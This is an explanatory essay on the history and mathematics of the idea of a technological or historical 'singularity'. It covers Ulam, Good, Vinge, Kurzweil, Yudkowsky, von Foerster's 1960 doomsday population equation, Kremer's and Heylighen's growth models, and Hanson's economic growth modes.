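# The "historical singularity" and the search for a name for a period of accelerating technological change

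## What "singularity" means and where the word came from

In writing about technology and history, a singularity is a break beyond which human life would change so much that earlier ways of understanding it stop working. The word comes from mathematics, and since the 1950s writers have used it for several independent ideas. Some mean an acceleration of history, in which each new technology hastens the next. Others mean a limit on prediction, a date past which no forecast is worth making. Most people now use the word to mean the arrival of machines more intelligent than humans, and several technology executives were talking about machines when they declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun. The reference entry at LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed the subject, includes both fast change in general and the building of minds superior to ours among the word's meanings, and evidence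 for one may not be evidence for the other.

### The mathematical and physical meanings

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or grows without limit. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* did much to popularise the word, uses the function y = 1/x as a standard example in its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), at the Kurzweil Library. When x is 0.1, y is 10, and when x is 0.001, y is 1,000. As x shrinks toward zero, y grows past any finite number but never reaches infinity, because the function has no value at zero. It is well behaved everywhere else.

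In notes for a talk, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (2005) pointed out that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regular property of a function disappears, whether or not anything becomes infinite there. For example, a graph with a sharp corner has a definite height at the corner but no definite slope.

Physicists adopted the word for black holes. When a massive star explodes, what remains can, in theory, collapse to a point of zero volume and infinite density, called the singularity. The event horizon is the surface around that point from within which light cannot escape. As Kurzweil notes, the horizon has a finite size, and the forces are finite anywhere someone could measure them. People who write about the future have borrowed two images from the black hole, often in the same paragraph: a centre where the known laws break down, and a horizon that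 an outside observer cannot see past, even though nothing there need be infinite.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and does not produce a singularity in the strict sense. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

The table shows the year in which each of two economies reaches a given multiple of its starting size. One doubles every 1,000 years. The other takes 1,000 years for its first doubling, 500 for its second, 250 for its third, and so on.

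| Size, as a multiple of the start | Constant doubling time | Doubling time that halves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 1,000 | year 1,000 |
| 4 | year 2,000 | year 1,500 |
| 8 | year 3,000 | year 1,750 |
| 1,024 | year 10,000 | year 1,998 |
| about 1 million | year 20,000 | about 17 hours before the end of year 2,000 |

The first economy eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date. The second doubles infinitely many times in 2,000 years, because 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … adds up to 2,000. After t years, it is 2,000/(2,000 − t) times its starting size. This is 1/x again, where x is the fraction of the 2,000 years remaining.

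An exponential quantity grows by the same percentage each year however large it gets, whereas in the hyperbolic example the percentage rises with the size of the economy, from 0.05 per cent a year at the start to 0.1 per cent once the economy has doubled and 0.2 per cent once it has quadrupled. No real economy will reach infinity, so the formula must stop applying before the date on which it gives an infinite value, either because some limit slows the growth or because some other rule takes over.

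In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) applies the same arithmetic to computers, drawing on earlier arguments by the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He supposes that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work and that human-level machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the next six months, the next three months, and the infinite series fits into four years. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level in the same four years. Chalmers accepts that physics forbids this, since the series could not continue in a universe with finite energy. He still thinks that speed and intelligence could rise to whatever the physical limits are, and he sees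 little reason to suppose that human brains are close to them.

Kurzweil's own singularity is exponential, and he acknowledges that growth rates stay finite and that there is no mathematical rupture. He argues that the rate of growth is itself growing exponentially, but that still gives a finite number at every date. He also places the present near the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and then explosive. However, a pure exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend on a graph moves whenever someone rescales the axes. Anyone who wants a date from an exponential trend therefore has to use a landmark from outside it, such as the year when computers match the brain.

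### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a break in history comes from Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann* (1958), written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He writes that these appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

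The whole account is one sentence about an undated conversation, in Ulam's words rather than von Neumann's. The exact wording also warrants some caution. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer dated 30 December 1957, held in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study (1957), Ulam said he had written his first draft in haste to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes.

Still, Ulam and von Neumann were mathematicians and would have known that "essential singularity" is a technical term. In the theory of functions of complex numbers, it is an isolated singularity near which the function comes as close as one likes to every possible value, so it approaches no limit, not even infinity. On the next page, Ulam describes von Neumann's knack for political forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is already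 known, but it cannot carry the function through an essential singularity. Von Neumann may therefore have meant a point where extrapolation from the past must fail, but Ulam does not explain the phrase.

Ulam's sentence does not mention artificial intelligence. The same memorial describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system, but Ulam does not connect either to the singularity. In his 1955 Fortune essay, *Can We Survive Technology*, von Neumann himself worried about a different problem, a crisis that arises because technological progress has to take place in an environment both "undersized and underorganized". He argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had run into a limit on safety, not on progress itself.

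In 1965 the statistician Irving John Good proposed a specific mechanism for the break, which he called an "intelligence explosion". It would begin with an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil and Chalmers both quote this passage but end the quotation just before that condition.

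Good's explosion begins with a single invention and does not need centuries of prior acceleration. In the conversation Ulam reported, by contrast, the acceleration was general and no one device was responsible. The two accounts are closer on prediction. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and asked who he was to guess what principles they would use.

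### How Vinge joined the word to superhuman intelligence

Vinge combined Ulam's word with Good's machine, though he says he thought of the word before he learned of the precursors. In a 2001 interview reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he traces "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel discussion. It occurred to him there that once machines matched human intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the results would be in some sense unknowable. In January 1983, the magazine *Omni* published a short piece by Vinge that he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

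In the *Omni* piece, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly describing a problem he faced as a novelist. He thought that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

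Ten years later, Vinge gave the idea its standard statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He argued that animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. Those minds could create even more intelligent ones, so each step would come sooner than the last. Vinge called this a singularity because people would have to discard their existing models at that point. He saw four ways to get there. One was artificial intelligence in the usual sense, through superhuman computers. The others were large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement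 of the human brain.

Vinge also gave dates. The critic Charles Platt had observed that for thirty years AI enthusiasts had been promising results within the next thirty. To avoid this ambiguity, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, an estimate based mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He allowed that it might never come, in which case he expected hardware progress to flatten early in the twenty-first century because engineers would be unable to automate the design work that further progress required.

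Vinge deliberately separates the two meanings in his 1993 paper. He quotes Ulam's sentence and remarks that von Neumann appears to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect. Vinge considers superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he says, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By that definition, a century of ever faster invention alone would not count as a singularity, however bewildering people found it.

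Vinge kept the older idea that foresight would be lost, but he was inconsistent about how completely. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. In notes from 2005, he claimed only that what comes after is less knowable than what came before, which is far easier to defend. He also distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning, from a soft takeoff, which would last years and is hardly a point at all, since people might dispute when it began and ended.

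Other people did not always keep to Vinge's distinction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in which a character credits the Singularity to "Vernor and Vinge" and explains it as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms everyone. The quoted lines don't mention a superhuman mind, so within six years of the *Omni* piece, Vinge's name was already attached to an idea much closer to von Neumann's.

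### Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil made acceleration central again. He defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its effects so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Superhuman intelligence is a large part of his account, but he presents it as the product of a trend that he traces back through biological evolution, and he expects it to come through a merger of people with their machines. He also promises that people will gain control over their own mortality, and that intelligence will eventually spread from Earth and saturate the matter of the universe.

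Kurzweil's account of the word's history keeps the quotation nearly the same but changes the idea considerably. He treats Ulam's sentence as a statement by von Neumann, leaves out the words about changes in the mode of human life, and reads the rest as a claim that human progress is exponential. Ulam wrote "ever accelerating", which fits exponential growth but also other kinds of acceleration.

More importantly, Kurzweil mostly gives up Vinge's idea that the future beyond the Singularity is unpredictable. He estimates that the rate of technical change doubles every decade, and calculates from this that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He expects computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s. He dates the Singularity itself to around 2045, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported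 when the book came out. He does say that the change will look like a rupture, but only from the "currently limited framework" of people who have not yet enhanced their minds.

### Three schools and two senses

By 2007 the confusion had begun to irritate people who took the subject seriously. That year Yudkowsky divided the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one, in a piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI.

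The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, is that new technology speeds up further technological development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will appear. The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable, because one would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. The core claim of the intelligence explosion school, in which Yudkowsky places himself and Good, is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is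 that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process quickly leads to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might make a forecast for 2099 by extending today's trend in computer hardware past the arrival of superhuman AI. The strong event horizon claim implies that nobody can make such a forecast. The strong intelligence explosion claim implies that the forecast is far too slow, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. Yudkowsky's argument seems right, and it is an objection to anyone who combines Kurzweil's dates with Vinge's view that the future becomes unpredictable. Of the three strong claims, the event horizon claim is the least convincing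 on its own. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue. A person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. But a spectator who cannot predict any of its moves can still predict with some confidence who will win.

He mistakenly credits Vinge with coining the word and takes the event horizon thesis to be its original meaning. Ulam had used the word in print 25 years before the *Omni* piece. Chalmers, writing in 2010, notes the earlier use in a footnote and distinguishes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers treats the recursive process that Good had called an explosion as the core meaning of "singularity", whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite.

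For the disputes about history and about the word, a simpler division will do. The historical sense is self-reinforcing technological change so fast that even the near future becomes hard to predict, whatever drives it. This is von Neumann's idea, as far as one sentence of Ulam's can establish it. The AI sense is the break expected when machines exceed human intelligence, and it combines Vinge's word with Good's mechanism. It has so far displaced the other that a complaint of 2023 was that the historical sense no longer has a name. (Historians also speak of the singularity of an event when they mean only that it is unique, which is close to the ordinary English meaning and implies nothing about speed.)

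Neither sense entails the other. A person can call the Industrial Revolution a singularity in the historical sense without having any opinion about computers, or expect a single laboratory to set off an intelligence explosion while believing that technology will have advanced at a steady pace until that week. The historical sense also requires both acceleration and a loss of foresight. Kurzweil's smooth curves show acceleration but imply that the future remains largely predictable. Testing a claim about a historical singularity means examining long records of population, output and invention, and asking how well people at the time could foresee what was coming. Those records provide little evidence about whether a machine can design a better machine.

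## The view that history is accelerating toward a single date

Since 1909, several writers have tried to work out where history leads if it is accelerating. They fit a rule to the past and project it forward to a date beyond which the rule cannot be extended. These dates have a poor record, but the later writers also explain why growth should keep speeding up, and their explanation deserves to be taken seriously regardless of how accurate the dates were.

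### Henry Adams's square roots

The American historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest attempts, almost half a century before Ulam put the word "singularity" into print. He dated his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" 1 January 1909, and it appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams took the term "phase" from physical chemistry, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance and steady heating produces a sudden change from one to the next. He believed human thought had passed through similar changes. In what he called the Religious Phase, which lasted tens of thousands of years, people explained the world by unseen powers. A Mechanical Phase began around 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and an Electric Phase was beginning by 1900, after the dynamo and the discovery of radium. Adams thought an average man of 1850 could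 follow Darwin but not the physicist James Clerk Maxwell.

Adams also wanted to measure the acceleration. By his estimate, society commanded about a thousand times more power in 1900 than in 1800, or ten doublings in a century. He first compared this with a comet falling toward the sun, but dropped the comparison because the comet speeds up far too slowly. He then supposed that thought obeys a "law of squares", as he believed electricity did, so that the average speed of each phase is the square of the previous phase's speed. By this rule, each phase lasts the square root of the time the previous one took.

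The Mechanical Phase, from 1600 to 1900, lasted 300 years. The Religious Phase must then have lasted 300 × 300 = 90,000 years, close to the age that anthropologists of the time allowed for human thought. The Electric Phase would last √300 years, which Adams rounded to seventeen and a half, and end in 1917. A final "Ethereal" Phase would last √17.5, or about four years, and bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams also considered extending the Mechanical Phase by a hundred years, which would make the two remaining phases last 20 years and about four and a half years, and move the end to around 2025.

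The rule is flawed whatever starting date is used, because its results depend on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but the same period is also 30 decades, whose square root is about 5.5 decades, or 55 years, and 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. The phases also never shrink to nothing, because repeated square roots of 300 give 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and so on toward 1. The phases would therefore continue endlessly, eventually lasting about a year each. Adams got an end date only because he stopped at the Ethereal Phase, in which he thought the mind would have nothing left to think about except itself.

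Adams knew he was guessing, and wrote that working out the formula should be left to physicists. Fifty years later, a physicist produced one that does reach infinity.

### The doomsday equation

On 4 November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. Von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The three collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that fitted them best. They arrived at

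N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula amounts to dividing about 180 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. When the time left halves, the population doubles, so every doubling takes about half of the time that remains. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the consequences: a doubling every five years by 2016, and every six months by the end of 2025.

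The simple formula fit the population estimates closely. They deviated from its curve by about 7 per cent on average, across two thousand years that included plagues, the fall of empires and the Industrial Revolution. The paper calculated that with the formula and the population figures up to his own day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the choice of a particular Friday was a joke. It also reported that the formula, run backward, gave a human population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

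The table compares the formula with rounded estimates of the actual population.

| Date | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |
| 1 July 2026 | about 480 billion | 8.3 billion | about 270% |

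The day has now passed. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that researchers marked it with a "Doomsday Conference" in a Vienna palace. The 2026 population in the table is the United Nations estimate, which Egypt's statistics agency cited in Sada El-Balad's *الإحصاء يعلن وصول سكان مصر لـ 108.6 مليون نسمة* (2026). In the same figures, the population grows by 0.83 per cent a year.

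Demographers had attacked the paper from the start. Letters to *Science* called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts. Two years later the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would be shown to be unreliable in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Dorn was wrong, because the formula did better than most demographers' own forecasts through the 1970s and 1980s. The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), estimates that the world's population fell behind the formula around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of it in 1994. By either account, the formula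 held for more than thirty years beyond its data, much longer than most curves fitted to social statistics.

But the growth rate fell behind the formula much earlier than the total population did. The formula required the rate to keep rising. According to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), it peaked in the early 1960s, soon after the paper was published. By the late 1970s the population was growing more slowly than the formula required, but the total stayed ahead of the formula for another fifteen years or so because of the earlier boom.

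The immediate reason is that people began to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Demographers call this the demographic transition. As countries grow richer and fewer children die, parents choose to have smaller families.

UA.News wrongly describes the failed forecast as exponential. Exponential growth at the formula's 1960 rate of 1.5 per cent a year would have brought the population to about 7.5 billion in 2026, not far from the actual figure. The forecast failed because von Foerster and his colleagues expected the growth rate itself to keep rising.

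### Why growth might feed on itself

In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food and attract predators. A colony of fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate, which lets them form coalitions against hunger, disease and other dangers, and larger coalitions may be more effective. They therefore let each person's contribution to growth rise with the number of people, and used the data to estimate how steeply.

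Economists later put the level of technology, T, at the centre of the argument.

1. In a world of farmers near subsistence, technology determines how many people the land can feed, and the population grows until it reaches that number. So N = bT, where b is a constant.
2. Every person has some small chance of inventing something useful. An invention, unlike a field, can serve a million people as well as it serves ten. Technology therefore improves by a percentage that is proportional to the number of people: dT/dt = cNT, where c is another constant.
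3. Because N is always proportional to T, the population must grow by the same percentage as technology. So dN/dt = cN².

The singularity comes entirely from that square. In ordinary exponential growth, doubling the population doubles the annual increase, but here it quadruples the increase. With the constant that fits von Foerster's data, a world of 1 billion people grows by about 5.6 million a year, or 0.56 per cent, and a world of 2 billion grows by about 22 million, or 1.1 per cent. If dN/dt = cN², then 1/N falls by the same amount, c, every year. It therefore reaches zero at a definite date, when N becomes infinite.

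The economist Michael Kremer gave this argument its best-known form in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which covers one million BC to 1990. If the argument is right, the population should have grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size, and Kremer found that for most of history it had. He also tested the argument by comparing populations that were cut off from one another by rising seas at the end of the last ice age. They began with similar technology, but the larger landmasses held more people and so should have advanced faster. By around 1500, as he expected, the Old World had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out.

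This is probably the best evidence for the mechanism, because it compares separate societies at one time and does not rely on a rising curve. But there are only five cases, and the Old World had other advantages, including more plants and animals suited to farming. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, rising income increases population growth while people are poor and reduces it once they are rich, so the explosion ends before the date at which the formula gives an infinite population.

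The anthropologist Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues dropped the assumption that the population is always exactly as large as technology allows. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, sets out their two equations:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

The population equation is the usual formula for growth that slows as the population, N, approaches a ceiling. The ceiling is bT, the number of people that current technology can support. The technology equation is the same as in step 2. A larger population invents more, which raises the ceiling and makes room for a still larger population. On the hyperbolic path, the population stays at a constant fraction of the ceiling while both rise rapidly. Heylighen reports that the model accounts for over 99 per cent of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962.

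That number is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the variation comes from the enormous rise of the last few centuries. Any curve that turns sharply upward at the right time will account for nearly all of it, and many of the early figures are rough estimates. More importantly, a good fit does not show which mechanism is at work. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, get the same hyperbola without technology by treating reproduction as an interaction between pairs. A population of N people contains about N²/2 possible pairs, so if growth is proportional to the number of pairs, it is again proportional to N². This is hard to believe as an account of human families, since a person in a country of 100 million does not have a hundred times as many children as a person in a country of 1 million. But their curve matches the data too, so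 the case for the technological mechanism has to come from evidence like Kremer's islands.

The step from greater productivity to more children failed in the 1960s. People kept inventing, but the population no longer rose to the number that technology could support.

### From population to technology

Francis Heylighen, a cybernetician at the Free University of Brussels, defends the view by arguing that only one of the two quantities, population, left the curve. He compares the demographic transition to the distinction biologists draw between species that have many short-lived offspring and species that invest heavily in a few. When life becomes less dangerous, he argues, investing more in each child works better. Parents have fewer children, but the children are healthier and better educated, and each is more likely to invent something. Better technology in turn improves health and education,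 so the feedback continues, with what he calls human potential in place of population. He concludes that technology should still be growing hyperbolically.

This is a reasonable way to rescue the mechanism, but it makes the claim much harder to check, because Heylighen admits that human potential, unlike population, is difficult to quantify. His main evidence for faster-than-exponential growth is the speed of long-distance communication. He estimates that a letter carried on horseback moved information at 0.03 bits per second, the telegraph at about 3, the first data links between computers in the 1960s at 300, and fibre-optic cables at billions. The later jumps are larger, but the first figure assumes that the rider carried a single letter. A rider with a thousand letters would have moved 30 bits per second, ten times as fast as Heylighen's telegraph. Patent counts, though a crude measure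 of invention, are also evidence against faster-than-exponential growth. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of US patents grew very rapidly until about 1860 and has followed an exponential trend since, with no sign of a hyperbola.

Kurzweil avoids the difficulty by leaving population out. According to his "law of accelerating returns", any evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to build the next, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. People designed the first computers with pen and paper, but now use existing computers to design new ones. As a technology becomes more useful, it also attracts more investment, and because of this second feedback Kurzweil expects the rate of exponential growth to increase as well.

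Kurzweil has an answer to the objection that every technology eventually reaches its limits. An individual technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. As it approaches its limit, he argues, the pressure to find a replacement grows, and a new S-curve begins on top of the old one. His main example is the amount of computation that a dollar buys. No single device could have kept that amount rising throughout the twentieth century, but it kept rising because engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits.

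This strong example shows that the limits of a particular device are a poor reason to forecast the end of progress. But calling the pattern a law goes further than the evidence, which covers one field over about a century. A replacement turned up each time, but that doesn't mean one always must, or that history as a whole keeps pace with the price of computation. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is also based on a computing landmark. He expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

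Neither Heylighen nor Kurzweil fully addresses the fact that research has so far depended on people. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that slowing population growth "cancelled" the singularity because of this dependence. In the world von Foerster described, greater wealth supported a larger population, which included more inventors. The machines of the Industrial Revolution could replace human muscle but not inventors. Alexander suggests that artificial intelligence may revive the old feedback by turning money into researchers directly, without waiting for people to be born and educated. If so, hyperbolic growth could resume.

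Heylighen puts the likely date at around 2040, give or take a decade or two, and supports it with a list of earlier estimates: Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, von Foerster's 2026, Kurzweil's 2045, and 2052 plus or minus ten years from the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who extrapolated population, economic and financial series. These four estimates don't measure the same thing. Vinge and Kurzweil worked from trends in computing, while von Foerster used population figures. Only von Foerster's date and Johansen and Sornette's come from formulas that go to infinity, and von Foerster's has already failed. The estimates fall within sixty years of one another, but this is weak evidence that history is converging on anything.

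### What the infinity stands for

None of these writers expects anything to become infinite. Heylighen says the speed of innovation would become infinite "for all practical purposes", but he treats the singularity as the point where extrapolation has to stop and the world enters a new phase under different laws. He compares it to single cells first joining to form many-celled organisms. In his version, people, their technology and most of the surrounding ecosystems would join into one global organism, with the internet's descendant as its brain. Adams used similar images in 1909. He thought the current of thought might stop flowing, leaving a long stationary period, or that people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as water turning into vapour.

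Von Foerster's intentions are harder to judge, because he never said how much of the paper was a joke. For *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and found that he had trained as a magician before leaving Austria, and that his draft had humanity "choke" to death before he settled on the funnier "be squeezed". MacEachern sees a serious cybernetic argument behind the joke. If people are so good at overcoming natural checks on their numbers, nothing external will stop the growth, and they must regulate it themselves. Von Foerster's paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, which would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than that without any such device, mostly because of couples' own decisions.

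The mathematics gives another reason not to take the infinity literally. The equation dN/dt = cN² treats population as a smooth quantity that can change at every instant, and the infinity comes from that approximation. Bellina and colleagues point out that if the model moves forward in separate steps, as real populations do, the numbers become absurdly large but remain finite at every date. Demographers made much the same point when they objected that the human population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby.

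If the infinity in a hyperbolic curve is taken to mean "a change of regime", the curve does carry some information, and for population it correctly indicated that a change was coming. But the date is only the latest point by which the change must happen. Population growth changed course in the 1960s, more than sixty years before the predicted date, and the new regime was one of slower growth and smaller families. A famine, a world government or a burst of superhuman invention would have fit the prediction equally well. A forecast of a break around 2040 has the same weakness unless the forecaster specifies beforehand what kind of change would qualify.

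## The view that history has already passed through singularities

Adams, von Foerster, Kurzweil and Heylighen all place the singularity in the future, but several economists and social scientists place it in the past, where there are records to examine. They disagree about how many singularities there have been. Some think history has gone through several, most recently the Industrial Revolution, and that another may follow. Others think the singularity that people still expect has already happened, and that it was the Industrial Revolution.

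### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson has made the most detailed case for several breaks. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper that he revised until late 2000, Hanson (1998) looked for a formula for the history of world product, the value of everything people produce. Nobody recorded that value until recently, so he used estimates that the economic historian Brad DeLong had derived from population figures by assuming that income per person changed little before modern times. Hanson replaced DeLong's figures for the earliest periods with newer estimates based on genetic evidence, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

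Hanson then tried to describe the series with a handful of exponential curves, which he calls growth modes, each with its own doubling time. A new mode starts as a tiny part of an economy dominated by the old one, but it grows so much faster that it eventually becomes the larger part and determines the overall growth rate. The sum of four such curves matched the estimates with an average error of 1.8 per cent. The best-fitting hyperbola, the kind of curve von Foerster used, had an average error of 10 per cent and went to infinity in 2004.

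One of the four curves, with a doubling time of 58 years, didn't correspond to anything in particular. It seemed to be there only because the economy had passed from farming to industry more gradually than a simple sum allows. Hanson therefore combined the modes with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace one another:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a controls how abruptly one gives way to the other, with higher values making the switch sharper. When a is 1, the two outputs add up. With this formula, Hanson needed only three modes, and the average error fell slightly, to 1.7 per cent. The best value of a was 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation is that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming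 and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for the factories, and farmers adopted many industrial inventions.

In 2008 Hanson restated the argument with rounder numbers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, and called each switch a singularity.

| Mode | Doubling time, working paper | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doubling time, 2008 article | Speed-up over the previous mode |
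|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | about 15 years | about 60 times |

The two figures for industry differ because, in the working paper's model, the industrial mode would not account for more than half of the economy until 2020. Hanson explained in a mailing-list message, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, that an economy halfway through a switch to a new mode grows at about half the rate it will eventually reach. An observed doubling time of 15 years was therefore consistent with an eventual 6.3 years. But the expected speed-up has not happened. By the usual measures, the world economy now grows by around 3 per cent a year, so it doubles in about 23 years.

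If the next switch resembles the earlier ones, the economy's doubling time will fall to weeks. In the working paper, Hanson divided 6.3 years by each speed-up he could estimate, including an earlier one between the growth of animal brains and the spread of human hunters, and got 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. The 2008 article gives a range of a week to a month. However, that range does not follow from the article's doubling time of 15 years, which gives about three weeks when divided by 250 and three months when divided by 60. The range is closer to what 6.3 years would give.

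Hanson estimates when the switch might come by counting doublings. By his 2008 figures, the economy doubled nine times under hunting and seven times under farming, and had doubled ten times under industry. If modes last for a similar number of doublings, the next one is overdue. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the next mode arrives by around 2075.

This is a lot to infer from two switches, or three if the size of animal brains counts as a kind of economy. Hanson is fairly open about this. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson (2000), he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". The modern figures also depend on DeLong (1998), who multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by an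 extra factor of four to allow for goods that did not exist then, a choice he described as somewhat arbitrary. A factor of four is two doublings, so this adjustment accounts for about two of the doublings that Hanson credits to industry.

Hanson's argument about what could cause another jump does not depend on the exact ratios. He points out that sectors such as farming, energy and transport each make up only a small part of a rich economy, so even a large improvement in one of them would barely change overall growth. Human labour is different because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages. If machines could do most mental work as well as people, investors could add workers far faster than the human population can grow. Hanson expected these machines to be software copies of scanned human brains, which would not have to be smarter than the people they were copied from.

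### Language, and Vinge's three stages

The software entrepreneur Brad Templeton suggests a break much older than the factory. Templeton (2004), in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, gives the creation of language as an example of the kind of change Vinge had in mind. An ancestor who had no language would not understand poetry, however long someone spent explaining it. In a comment under the post, Templeton adds that there have been a few singularities before and may be more, so he would not capitalise the word.

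Language fits Vinge's idea of a gap in understanding better than farming or industry does, since a Roman farmer could presumably have learned to run a steam engine. But nobody knows how language arose or how long it took. There is also no sign that our speechless ancestors made forecasts, so it is a little odd to say that they lost their foresight.

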